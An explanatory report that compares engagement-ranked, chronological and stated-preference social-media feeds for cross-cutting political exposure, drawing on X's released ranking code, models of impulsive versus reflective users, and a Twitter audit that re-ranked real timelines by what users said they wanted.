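# Does stated-preference ranking reduce echo chambers? Cross-cutting exposure in user-curated and engagement-ranked feeds

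## What the feeds are and what counts as an echo chamber

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter) shows a user who opens the app. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the platform has to choose an order. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, like, reply to, share or linger on them. Many critics of this method prefer stated-preference ranking, in which the platform asks users what they want to see and orders posts by their answers. Some researchers expect this change to bring more posts from the other political side into a user's feed, while others expect users to ask for posts from their own side and receive them.

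### How an engagement-ranked feed works

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that these systems are simple in outline and similar across platforms. X's system is the easiest to examine because the company has published large parts of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the version released in 2025 assembles the "For You" timeline.

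X's software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The software finds the rest, from accounts the user does not follow, using models of the user's interests and past interactions. These candidates are the content pool, the set of posts available for ranking. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

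Next, a machine-learning model makes 15 separate predictions about how the user would react to each remaining post. X published a newer version of the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The documentation from X (2026) lists the actions this version predicts, including liking, replying, reposting, expanding a photo, dwelling on the post and following its author, as well as blocking, muting and reporting.

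The software then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{Score}(u,p)=\sum_{k} w_k \, P(k \mid u,p)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $p$ is the post, $k$ runs over the kinds of engagement, $P(k \mid u,p)$ is the predicted probability that the user reacts in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, so a higher predicted chance of any of them lowers a post's score. The software then makes a few adjustments. For example, the 2025 code by default multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75. Finally, it sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones, with advertisements mixed in.

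The weights can change which post ranks first even when the user's tastes stay the same. In 2023 the researcher Solomon Messing reported figures from Twitter's documentation under which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. The same user has a 3% chance of liking an inflammatory political post and a 1% chance of replying. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.154 and the political post 0.30, so the political post ranks first. With a reply weight of 5, the photo ranks first, 0.11 to 0.08. Bekavac and Mayer point out that the 2025 release contains 30 weights, all set to zero by default, and that X does not publish the values it uses. Outsiders can therefore see which behaviours X predicts but not how much each one counts towards a post's rank.

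Other platforms use different terms in the sum. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes Facebook's target as a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube's as expected watch time. None of these platforms predicts individual users' behavior very well. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with only a little over 5% even on TikTok.

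Platforms rank posts by engagement partly to make money. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, session length, engagement and return visits are proxies for attention, which the companies sell to advertisers. Narayanan adds that engagement is easier to measure. A platform learns within seconds whether someone clicked on a post, but it cannot easily tell whether the post left them better informed or more content a month later.

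*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes engagement-based ranking as optimising for revealed preferences, meaning what a user's behaviour, such as clicking, seems to show that they want. A stated preference is what the user says they want when asked. Real systems can use both. Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a user pressing "not interested in this tweet", which is a clear statement of preference.

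### Following is already a choice

A chronological feed shows the newest posts from followed accounts without predicting engagement. On platforms with a repost button, it usually also shows what those accounts repost, so users still see posts from accounts they don't follow. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling, and a chronological feed is an obvious way to comply.

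A user-curated feed is one whose content the user chose deliberately, whether by following accounts, setting controls or picking posts. A chronological feed fits this definition because the user chose which accounts to follow. Researchers often use the chronological feed as the baseline for judging an algorithm, which is reasonable, but the baseline is not neutral because it reflects those choices. If a socialist follows forty socialists and nobody else, their chronological feed will be socialist even without a ranking model.

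Milli and colleagues point out two further complications. First, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one holds constant whom the user follows, but it doesn't show which posts from those accounts the user would have picked. If the ranked feed is angrier, the algorithm may be exploiting a reflex, or the user may like the angry posts and never have had a way to ask for them. Second, people tend to follow accounts they come across in their feeds, so after a few years of engagement ranking, the algorithm has partly shaped whom they follow.

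### Four levels at which people can state a preference

"What users say they want" could mean several things, and the level at which someone asks the question can change the answer.

- Account: a user follows a newspaper, or mutes an uncle.
- Topic: a user moves a slider to get more science and less crime. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, cite an experimental news service with sliders of this sort.
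- Single post: a user looks at one tweet and answers whether they want to see tweets like it, which is the question Milli and colleagues put to people on Twitter.
- General value: a user says that a feed should be accurate, or should carry diverse views, without pointing to any post at all.

A person can sincerely endorse viewpoint diversity and still, without contradiction, say no to each of the next ten posts from the other party, since those posts may be stupid or insulting. But a system that ranks by the stated value will build a very different feed from one that ranks by the ten answers. Ranking by the value also takes more work from the system's designer, who has to decide which posts count as diverse.

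Answers about single posts are precise but hard to collect. Kim and colleagues relay an objection from earlier work on recommender systems that nobody can rate every post they meet, and that ratings of a few posts generalise badly. A platform that wanted to rank this way would have to collect some answers and predict the rest. If a yes counts as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1, the expected score of a post is $P(\text{yes} \mid u,p) - P(\text{no} \mid u,p)$, which is the same kind of weighted sum as before, with predicted answers in place of predicted clicks.

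### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

Worry about personalised news is older than the engagement-ranked feed. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked what would happen to democracy once people could filter out everything except what they wished to see. He borrowed the phrase "the Daily Me" from Nicholas Negroponte of MIT to describe a news package whose parts the reader has chosen in advance. One example in his essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) was Zatso.com, which assembled a personal newscast based on which television stories users said interested them. Most of the other services he listed also delivered what users had specified.

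Sunstein originally criticised something close to stated-preference ranking. He based his argument on group polarisation, a finding from social psychology that people who already lean one way move further in that direction after talking among themselves. They hear a lopsided set of arguments, and they adjust their positions to stay in good standing with the group. Sunstein concluded that a democracy needs encounters that people did not choose, such as those on a city street or in a general newspaper, and some experiences that most citizens share.

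The publisher's description of Sunstein's revised edition, *Republic.com 2.0*, refers to people using the internet "to listen and speak only to the like-minded", which is about the closest the early material comes to a definition. In *Simple Explanations in a Complex World*, the media scholar Axel Bruns complains that Sunstein described the echo chamber only vaguely and that the term has since been applied to all sorts of things. Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella gave a firmer definition in 2008, which the Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* adopts. They define an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that can both magnify the messages inside it and insulate them from rebuttal. In practice, this is a setting in which a person sees almost only like-minded content, meaning political posts from their own side, whatever the cause.

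The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in the 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, and the concept includes a claim about its cause. In a published extract, *Cause for Concern*, Pariser argues that prediction engines use people's past behavior to predict what they will want next, and so surround each person with a separate universe of information. Pariser thought three things about this were new. Each person is alone in their bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. The bubble is invisible, because sites do not reveal who they assume the user is. And nobody chooses to enter it, whereas a person who turns on Fox News or opens *The Nation* knows what sort of filter they are choosing. Pariser mainly had search engines in mind in 2011 and, as Bruns recounts, shifted the emphasis to social media feeds in 2015.

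The Reuters Institute uses "filter bubble" to mean an echo chamber that ranking algorithms produce through personalisation, without any active choice by the user. Every filter bubble is therefore an echo chamber, and a feed with plenty of opposing content is neither. An echo chamber can exist without a filter bubble, as when a socialist follows forty socialist accounts in a chronological feed. Heavy personalisation can also occur without an echo chamber. For example, a feed might be personalised for a user who loves gardening and quarrels with conservatives, and show mostly gardening posts and posts by conservatives. That feed would be a private universe of information in Pariser's looser sense, even though it included many political opponents.

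Both terms refer to everything a person sees, so they are hard to apply to a single app. The Reuters Institute argues that data from one platform cannot establish an echo chamber, because someone with a partisan Twitter feed may also watch the BBC every evening. Findings also vary with what researchers measure. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) covers 129 studies and finds that studies of who connects with whom online often support the echo chamber hypothesis, while studies of what people see across the wider media tend to challenge it. A study of one feed can show whether that feed pushes a person towards or away from an echo chamber, but not that they are in one.

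### Two measures that can disagree

Cross-cutting exposure is the share of the political posts a reader sees in a feed that come from the other side. Viewpoint balance is how evenly the feed mixes left and right, regardless of the reader's own side. If a feed has $L$ posts from the left and $R$ from the right, a liberal's cross-cutting exposure is $R/(L+R)$ and a conservative's is $L/(L+R)$. A simple index of balance is $1-|L-R|/(L+R)$, which runs from 0 for a one-sided feed to 1 for an even split.

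Take a feed with ten political posts in it:

| Posts in the feed | Viewpoint balance | Cross-cutting exposure of a liberal | Cross-cutting exposure of a conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 left, 5 right | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 left, 1 right | 0.2 | 10% | 90% |

The even feed is balanced for every reader. The lopsided feed, which is nearly all liberal, is unbalanced for every reader, but it is almost entirely cross-cutting for a conservative and almost entirely like-minded for a liberal. Averaging across readers can hide this difference. If one liberal and one conservative read the lopsided feed, their mean cross-cutting exposure is 50%, the same as with the even feed.

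The names of published measures can be misleading. Kim and colleagues report a score called "Cross-Cutting Exposure@k" for the top $k$ posts of a feed, which runs from 0 for a single ideology to 1 for a perfectly even mix. This score measures viewpoint balance, because it does not depend on the reader's own politics. Milli and colleagues sorted political tweets by whether they matched the reader's side, the opposing side or neither, so their figures are evidence about cross-cutting exposure.

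Neither measure captures tone. A patient argument for lower taxes and a sneer at everyone who disagrees count the same if both come from the other side. A feed could also become friendlier and more one-sided at the same time. Researchers therefore separately track out-group animosity, which is the anger or hostility a post expresses towards the political side its author opposes.

### What the two sides expect

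People who blame engagement ranking for echo chambers distinguish impulse from reflection. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues, whose theory Milli and colleagues set out to test, argue that ranking systems exploit a human bias towards prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional content. Amanda Agan and colleagues add that quick, intuitive reactions are the most prone to bias, so an algorithm trained on what people linger on and tap will learn the bias too. The system then treats each reaction as an endorsement and supplies more of the same. If this is what narrows people's feeds, letting them choose more deliberately should help, because on reflection they might well ask for accuracy and a range of views.

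Those who fear that stated-preference ranking would worsen echo chambers think that asking people to reflect would make little difference, because people prefer their own side and know it. Sunstein still held this view in a 2017 interview republished by Harvard Law School, in which he said that freedom of choice "can produce self-sorting". The Reuters Institute likewise attributes echo chambers, where they exist, mainly to self-selection by a small and highly partisan minority. Bruns, who doubts that echo chambers are common, cites an example from the 2016 US election. Many Facebook users told the Pew Research Center that they had tried and failed to remove pro-Trump or pro-Clinton posts from their feeds, either because the posts came from people they needed to keep or because Facebook's filters were too weak. Better filters would presumably have given them the narrower feed they wanted.

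Both arguments have gaps. Impulse and reflection differ, but that doesn't establish which way they differ on politics. On reflection, a user might want to see less shouting and also fewer opponents, and some impulsive clicks may go to opponents out of irritation. As for the other argument, people who like their own camp may not want to shut out the other one, and Bruns cites research suggesting that seeking out allies and avoiding opponents are separate habits. In the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan rejects the either-or framing entirely and attributes such outcomes to people and algorithms acting on each other.

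Two studies have tested the question directly, and their results differ. Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets from people's real timelines by what those people said they wanted, which reduced the share of tweets from the other political side. Kim and colleagues had young adults build news feeds by hand, and these were about as politically mixed as an engagement-ranked feed made from the same posts.

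## How ranking and the mix of available posts set exposure

The two direct tests drew on different pools of posts, which may explain part of their disagreement. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of which Twitter's engagement algorithm had already picked for that person. Kim and colleagues asked participants to build a feed for an invented user, so the posts did not come from the participants' own timelines. Ranking can move posts up or down in a feed, but it cannot add posts that the pool lacks.

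### A formula for cross-cutting exposure

Suppose a pool contains $N$ political posts, and a share $q$ of them comes from the side opposite the reader's. The pool then holds $qN$ cross-cutting posts and $(1-q)N$ like-minded ones. Suppose also that the ranking puts a fraction $r$ of the like-minded posts into the feed and a fraction $wr$ of the cross-cutting posts. The number $w$ is the rate at which the ranking picks opponents relative to allies. At $w=1$ it treats them alike, and at $w=0.5$ an opponent's post has half the chance of an ally's. The cross-cutting share of the feed is

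$$E=\frac{qN\cdot wr}{qN\cdot wr+(1-q)N\cdot r}=\frac{qw}{qw+1-q}$$

The size of the pool and the fraction $r$ cancel out. Written as odds, the formula is $E/(1-E)=w\cdot q/(1-q)$, so the pool sets the starting odds and the ranking multiplies them. Here are four cases:

| Cross-cutting share of the pool ($q$) | Relative selection rate ($w$) | Cross-cutting share of the feed ($E$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
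| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 12% |

The reader of the balanced pool sees 33% cross-cutting posts even under the ranking that disfavours opponents, while the reader of the lopsided pool sees only 12% under the ranking that favours them. To show the reader of the lopsided pool an even split, a ranking would have to pick opponents' posts at nine times the rate of allies' posts. A study is therefore likely to find a fair amount of cross-cutting exposure if it starts from a balanced pool, whichever ranking it tests, and little if it starts from a lopsided one.

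Ranking still matters in a lopsided pool. Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 1.2 adds only about 6 percentage points to the opposing side's share of political posts there, compared with 21 in the balanced pool, but it more than doubles that share. The increase is more significant if the goal is some regular contact with the other side than if it is an even mix.

The formula also gives the share of political posts that are cross-cutting, not their number, so a feed with a lower share can still contain more of them. A reader sees about three cross-cutting posts in a feed where they make up a third of 10 political posts, but six in a feed where they make up a fifth of 30.

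### Long feeds and small pools

As a feed grows to include the whole pool, all rankings converge on the same cross-cutting share. If the pool has ten posts from each side, a feed of ten posts could be anywhere from 0% to 100% cross-cutting. A feed of eighteen must include at least eight posts from each side, so it must be between 44% and 56% cross-cutting. A feed of twenty is 50% cross-cutting in any order. At that point $w$ equals 1, and ranking affects only which posts the reader sees first.

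Real platforms are far from this limit. X's software selects from well over a thousand candidates, and Milli and colleagues cite an audit in which users viewed an average of 30 tweets per session. Selecting so few posts from so many can turn a mild preference into heavy sorting. Suppose scores for posts from each side follow a bell curve, and opponents' posts score 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. A cutoff that admits half of the like-minded posts admits 38% of the opposing ones, which makes $w$ about 0.76. With the same preferences, a cutoff that admits only the top 1% of like-minded posts admits 0.43% of the opposing ones, and $w$ drops to 0.43. A test that keeps ten tweets out of twenty could therefore understate how strongly the same preferences would sort a full-sized pool.

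A full-sized pool may also contain better posts from the other side, which would have the opposite effect. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome civil posts from opponents, but that the small set they re-ranked may have contained few of them. So $w$ partly depends on the pool too, because a reader who rejects insults from the other party might still accept arguments from it.

### What sets the mix on a real platform

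*Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) distinguishes three routes by which political posts reach people: users follow sources they like, their contacts pass on material from elsewhere, and the platform inserts posts from accounts outside the user's network. The pool's cross-cutting share, $q$, is the average of the cross-cutting shares of these routes, weighted by how many posts each supplies. Suppose 60% of a reader's candidate political posts come from followed accounts, and 5% of those are cross-cutting. The other 40% are recommended, and 30% of those are cross-cutting. Then $q$ is 15%. If recommendations grew to 60% of the pool, $q$ would rise to 20%.

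Recommended posts are not necessarily more mixed than posts from followed accounts. Platforms choose many of them by predicting the user's interests, which could fill the pool with posts similar to those the user already sees. Barrie and colleagues also warn that a recommender can favour particular viewpoints across a whole platform. That would raise $q$ for one side's supporters and lower it for the other's.

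The pool also depends on who posts and shares. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) finds that users with no identifiable political leaning view and click on many news links, but actively engage with them much less often per view. This suggests that a large, politically disconnected audience reads what a more partisan group shares. The partisan group's shares supply posts to the feed, and its reactions help determine which posts platforms promote.

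Over time, $w$ also changes $q$. People follow accounts they meet in their feeds, and Milli and colleagues add that writers may learn to produce whatever the algorithm rewards. If a reader's pool is 20% cross-cutting and the new ranking has $w=0.5$, cross-cutting posts make up 11% of the feed at first. If the reader then follows fewer opponents and the cross-cutting share of the pool falls to 10%, the share in the feed falls to 5% with no further change in the ranking, a drop that a one-day test would miss.

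### Impulsive and reflective selves

Stated-preference ranking will change the political mix users see from a given pool only if its $w$ differs from that of engagement ranking. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) formally explain why the two rankings might pick different posts. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, without knowing whether the guest loves chips or was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

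Their model divides the user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. "System 2" is reflective, thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- $c$ is the cost of each item, meaning what the user could have gained by doing something else.
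- $s$ is the "span", the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- $m$ is the "moreishness", the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user carries on automatically.

A session has two phases. System 2 stays interested for $1/(1-s)$ items on average and gains $v-c$ from each. System 1 may then keep the user scrolling for another $m/(1-m)$ items, each of which costs $c$ and gives nothing back. If the user visits at all, the expected benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are

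$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-c}{1-s}-\frac{mc}{1-m},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-s}+\frac{m}{1-m}$$

If the first expression is negative, system 2 foresees this and stays away.

With $v=1.5$, $c=1$, $s=0.9$ and $m=0$, the average session lasts 10 items and is worth 5 to the user. If the platform finds content with the same value and span but a moreishness of 5/6, sessions grow to 15 items and their worth falls to zero. If it instead keeps moreishness at zero and finds content that holds system 2's interest for 15 items, sessions also last 15 items but are worth 7.5. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't use it to tell whether it has helped its users. In the first case, users will suddenly quit if the platform increases moreishness any further.

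Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging available content is strictly worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also show that maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. On a platform like that, switching to stated preferences would help users little.

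The model has no political variables, so predicting cross-cutting exposure requires an assumption about which side's posts are moreish and which are valuable. If readers can't resist an opponent's foolish posts but regret the time they spend on them, engagement ranking will show more posts by opponents than ranking by system 2's preferences would. If readers can't resist cheering for their own side but value a good opposing argument on reflection, engagement ranking will show fewer. If the moreish posts are celebrity gossip, the two rankings could differ greatly but show the same political mix. The model gives a reason to expect that asking people what they want would change their feeds, but it doesn't predict which way the political balance would move.

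Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of system 2 preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues treat surveys as noisy evidence of what users want, and point out that they produce far less data than behaviour does. They measure engagement by session length, whereas X adds up predictions of particular actions. The choice of which actions to count greatly affects $w$.

### Anger and approval

Some evidence suggests that engagement ranking lowers $w$. *Automating Automaticity*, by Agan, Davenport and colleagues, compares two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from how people interact with friends' posts, which they do fairly automatically, and it was less likely to show white users posts by Black friends and Muslim users posts by Hindu friends. "People You May Know" learns from whom people choose as friends, a more deliberate decision, and the researchers detected no such bias in it. In their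 lab experiment with movie reviews, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute, participants favoured their own group more when they had to choose in a hurry, and a recommender trained on the hurried choices was more biased than one trained on the unhurried ones.

These tests looked at racial and religious groups, and politics may work differently. Many people who would be ashamed to avoid a friend's posts because of the friend's race will readily say that they avoid posts from the other party. Milli and colleagues, who found the opposite result, suggest that political favouritism may partly reflect people's considered preferences.

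Anger can push $w$ up under engagement ranking. Dolan (2024), in *The confrontation effect revealed*, describes experiments in which Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz bought Facebook advertisements about gun control, Obamacare and Donald Trump and showed them to liberals and conservatives. More than 500,000 Americans saw the posts, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*. People clicked and commented more on posts that opposed their views, in some cases four times as much, which Mochon and Schwartz call the "confrontation effect". If a ranking picked opposing posts at four times the rate of allied ones, a pool with 10% cross-cutting posts would yield a feed with 31%. But four was the high end of the results, and the posts were paid advertisements on topics chosen to provoke.

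In another experiment, Mochon and Schwartz showed 802 people tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. They asked some whether they wanted to comment and others whether they wanted to see more from the same source. People were more likely to comment when a tweet contradicted their views, but less likely to ask for more. A ranking trained on the comments would have $w$ above 1, and one trained on the requests would have $w$ below 1. Stated-preference ranking could plausibly reduce cross-cutting exposure in this way, although the experiment covered a single, heated topic.

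Likes and shares follow a different pattern from comments. Barrie and colleagues built a copy of a social media site and ran one study in the UK and three in the US. Participants had two minutes to browse a randomly ordered feed of 100 or 120 political posts, split evenly between left and right. The site showed only the first 100 or so characters of each post, and participants could click "Read more" to expand it, like it or share it. For a participant one standard deviation further to the right, the odds of expanding a right-wing post relative to a left-wing one were 1.08 times as high. For likes and shares, the odds ratio was about 1.9.

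We can roughly convert these ratios into values of $w$ by assuming that the average participant treats both sides equally. For someone one standard deviation from the average, ranking by "Read more" clicks gives a $w$ of about 0.93, and ranking by likes or shares gives about 0.53. In a balanced pool, the resulting feeds would be 48% and 34% cross-cutting. Barrie and colleagues caution that a post's politics may be more obvious on real platforms than in their shortened posts, so people there might open the other side's posts less often.

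Engagement ranking therefore has no single value of $w$. A formula that rewards likes will tend to favour allies, while one that gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like, as Twitter's reportedly did in 2023, could favour opponents. Two platforms that rank by engagement could differ more from each other in political mix than either does from a feed ranked by stated preferences.

### A popularity ranking tested on people

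The studies above measure reactions to fixed sets of posts, but in a live feed, one user's reactions change what the next user sees. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested this feedback loop with a mathematical model, simulations and human participants.

Each participant saw ten news items about one event, two each from the extreme left, moderate left, centre, moderate right and extreme right. The researchers took these positions from ratings of the news outlets. Participants clicked on one item, read it and said whether they would like it, share it, both or neither. They did this once for each of four topics: gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

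The software ranked items by popularity and kept separate scores for left, centre and right users. A click added 1 point to an item's score in the user's own group. If the user also liked or shared the item, the click added $1+\eta$ points, where $\eta$ is the reward for engagement. The item's scores in the other two groups rose by $(1-\lambda)$ times as much, where $\lambda$ is the degree of personalisation. At $\lambda=0$ everyone saw the same ranking, and at $\lambda=1$ each group's ranking depended only on its own members. With $\eta=100$, a click followed by a like counted 101 times as much as a click alone.

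In the first experiment, 432 people saw the items in random order. Centrists clicked on items matching their own position about twice as often as expected by chance, and people at the extremes did so about 1.5 times as often. About half of those at the extremes then liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. Moving an item up one place made people slightly more likely to click on it (1.09 times as likely).

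The second experiment had 1,534 participants and rankings that changed as people used them. It compared a neutral ranking ($\lambda=0$, $\eta=0$) with one that combined full personalisation and a heavy engagement reward ($\lambda=1$, $\eta=100$). Average positions in the list, where 1 is the top, came out as follows:

| Ranking and audience | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
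|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, all users | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Engagement, left users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Engagement, centre users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Engagement, right users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Under the engagement ranking, left and right users clicked about 20% more on extreme items from their own side, mostly in place of centrist news. Clicks on items matching the user's own position rose by 13% overall. The average position of clicked items moved further from the centre on every topic, though the shift was not statistically significant for climate change. Left and right users' clicks also moved further apart on every topic except gender policies.

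The pool in this experiment was balanced by design, and participants could scroll through all of it, so the ranking could change only the order. Applying the 1.09 position effect to the average positions gives a rough estimate of how much attention shifted. With centrist items excluded, the opposing side's share of attention falls from about 46% to 41% for a left user and from 54% to 42% for a right user. These shifts are modest, as expected when everyone can see the whole pool. On a real platform, users don't see an item that drops far enough down the list.

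D'Ignazi and colleagues tested only two combinations of settings on people, so the human data can't separate the effects of personalisation and the engagement reward. Their simulations suggest that personalisation does more to drive left and right apart. Each ranking had only three independent runs per topic, and the significance tests treat individual clicks as the unit. The pattern holds when the researchers group clicks into blocks of 10 to 50, but three runs are too few for a test that treats each run as the unit.

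Neither ranking used stated preferences, so the experiment compares engagement and personalisation with a shared popularity list, not with asking people what they want. It also left out comments, and D'Ignazi and colleagues think that richer signals like these might strengthen the effect they found. The confrontation effect suggests a different outcome for political mix, because angry comments from left-wing users would have pushed right-wing items up the left's own list.

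## The Twitter audit: re-ranking real timelines by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users which tweets from their own timelines they wanted to see, then re-ranked the tweets by those answers. They collected the data in February 2023, before Twitter became X, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2025. The researchers assembled the re-ranked feeds after the survey, so nobody scrolled through them.

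### Two feeds from each person

The researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a website where people do paid research tasks. Participants had to live in the United States, use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 people. Each installed a browser extension that copied the top of their engagement-ranked timeline while an overlay hid the page, so they didn't see the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers collected the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They kept the first ten tweets from each timeline, excluding advertisements.

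On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both timelines. Participants saw each of these only once, so they typically judged 17 or 18 different tweets, which the researchers describe as approximately twenty. Tweets from the two timelines came in random order. For each one, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether it was about a political or social issue. If it was, they placed it on a five-point scale from far left to far right and said how it made them feel about people on the left and on the right. If they placed it on the left or right, they also said whether it was hostile to the other side.

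The last question measured stated preference by asking participants whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like this one. They could answer yes, indifferent or no.

The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. Participants could take it once in each of four waves between 11 and 27 February, and 806 people gave 1,730 usable responses. The analysis averaged each person's responses before averaging across people, so each of the 169 people who took part in all four waves counted the same as each of the 359 who took part once.

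### What the engagement feed added

Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. They measured effects in standard deviations (SD) of participants' averages in the chronological feed.

Tweets in the engagement feed were more partisan than those in the chronological feed by 0.24 SD. Partisanship was scored from 0 for a moderate or non-political tweet to 2 for one on the far left or far right. The average was 0.202 in the engagement feed and 0.151 in the chronological feed, both low because most of the tweets weren't political. Tweets expressing out-group animosity made up 11.6% of the engagement feed and 8.5% of the chronological feed, also a difference of 0.24 SD. After reading tweets from the engagement feed, people felt worse about their political out-group by 0.17 SD and slightly better about their own side.

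Overall, participants wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's (0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18 SD). Milli and colleagues report in their supplement that participants said they did not want 22% of the political tweets in the engagement feed and 16% of those in the chronological feed. For tweets of all kinds, the figure was 13% in both feeds.

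This is evidence that the algorithm was not simply choosing the political tweets people would have chosen for themselves, but the gap is modest. Participants said they were willing to see again 56% of the political tweets the engagement algorithm picked, compared with 60% of those in the chronological feed.

### Opposing tweets before any re-ranking

The engagement feed also contained more tweets from the other side. In an earlier version of the study, Milli and colleagues reported that the out-group's share of political tweets was 11% in the chronological feed and 16% in the engagement feed. The supplement gives separate figures for left-leaning and right-leaning participants:

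| Readers and feed | Own side | Moderate | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readers, chronological | 48% | 41% | 11% |
| All readers, engagement | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Left-leaning, chronological | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| Left-leaning, engagement | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Right-leaning, chronological | 42% | 37% | 21% |
| Right-leaning, engagement | 44% | 35% | 21% |

Engagement ranking doubled cross-cutting exposure for left-leaning readers and left it unchanged for right-leaning ones. The researchers suggest that right-leaning readers started from a higher level because most Twitter users lean left.

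The extra partisan tweets mostly replaced moderate ones. News organisations post constantly, so they fill a feed sorted by time. Tweets from *The New York Times* appeared 529 times in the chronological feeds and 135 times in the engagement feeds, and the drop for Reuters was even larger. If readers rated many news reports as moderate, the loss of news tweets would explain much of the fall in the moderate share.

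The earlier version concluded that Twitter's algorithm showed no sign of creating a filter bubble, which is fair as a comparison with the chronological feed. But tweets from users' own side still outnumbered opposing ones by about three to one in the engagement feed, and many of the opposing tweets were hostile.

### Building a feed from the answers

To build the stated-preference timeline, Milli and colleagues scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no. If a tweet quoted or replied to another, they treated the pair as one item and averaged the two answers. They kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. They did not preregister this analysis, and they call it exploratory.

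The table below shows how three rankings differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. The last column shows a variant that penalises hostile tweets. The figures come from the supplement, where the tables for the two new timelines label those timelines' averages "Eng. Mean", as if they belonged to the engagement feed.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
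|---|---|---|---|
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Out-group animosity | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | 0.06 | 1.11 | 1.12 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the partisanship, animosity and anger that engagement ranking had added. The large gain in satisfaction in the last row was inevitable, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to measure satisfaction. A platform that had to predict users' answers would gain less.

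Partisanship fell almost entirely because the new timeline contained fewer tweets from the reader's out-group. Of the three timelines, it had the highest share of political tweets from the reader's own side and the lowest share from the other side. The shares in the existing feeds imply that more than about 50% of its political tweets came from the reader's own side and less than about 11% from the other. Political exposure was therefore clearly narrower than in the engagement feed, where 16% came from the other side, and it was also narrower than in the chronological feed. The re-ranking method did not guarantee these results.

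Animosity fell just as unevenly, since participants tolerated hostility toward their opponents. Tweets attacking the reader's out-group made up 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the stated-preference feed. Nearly all of the reduction came from tweets attacking the reader's own side.

Although the stated-preference feed was calmer, the researchers detected no significant difference between it and the engagement feed in how readers felt about either party. This may be because a third of the political tweets in the calmer feed still attacked the other side, and the feed showed fewer tweets from that side to counter the attacks.

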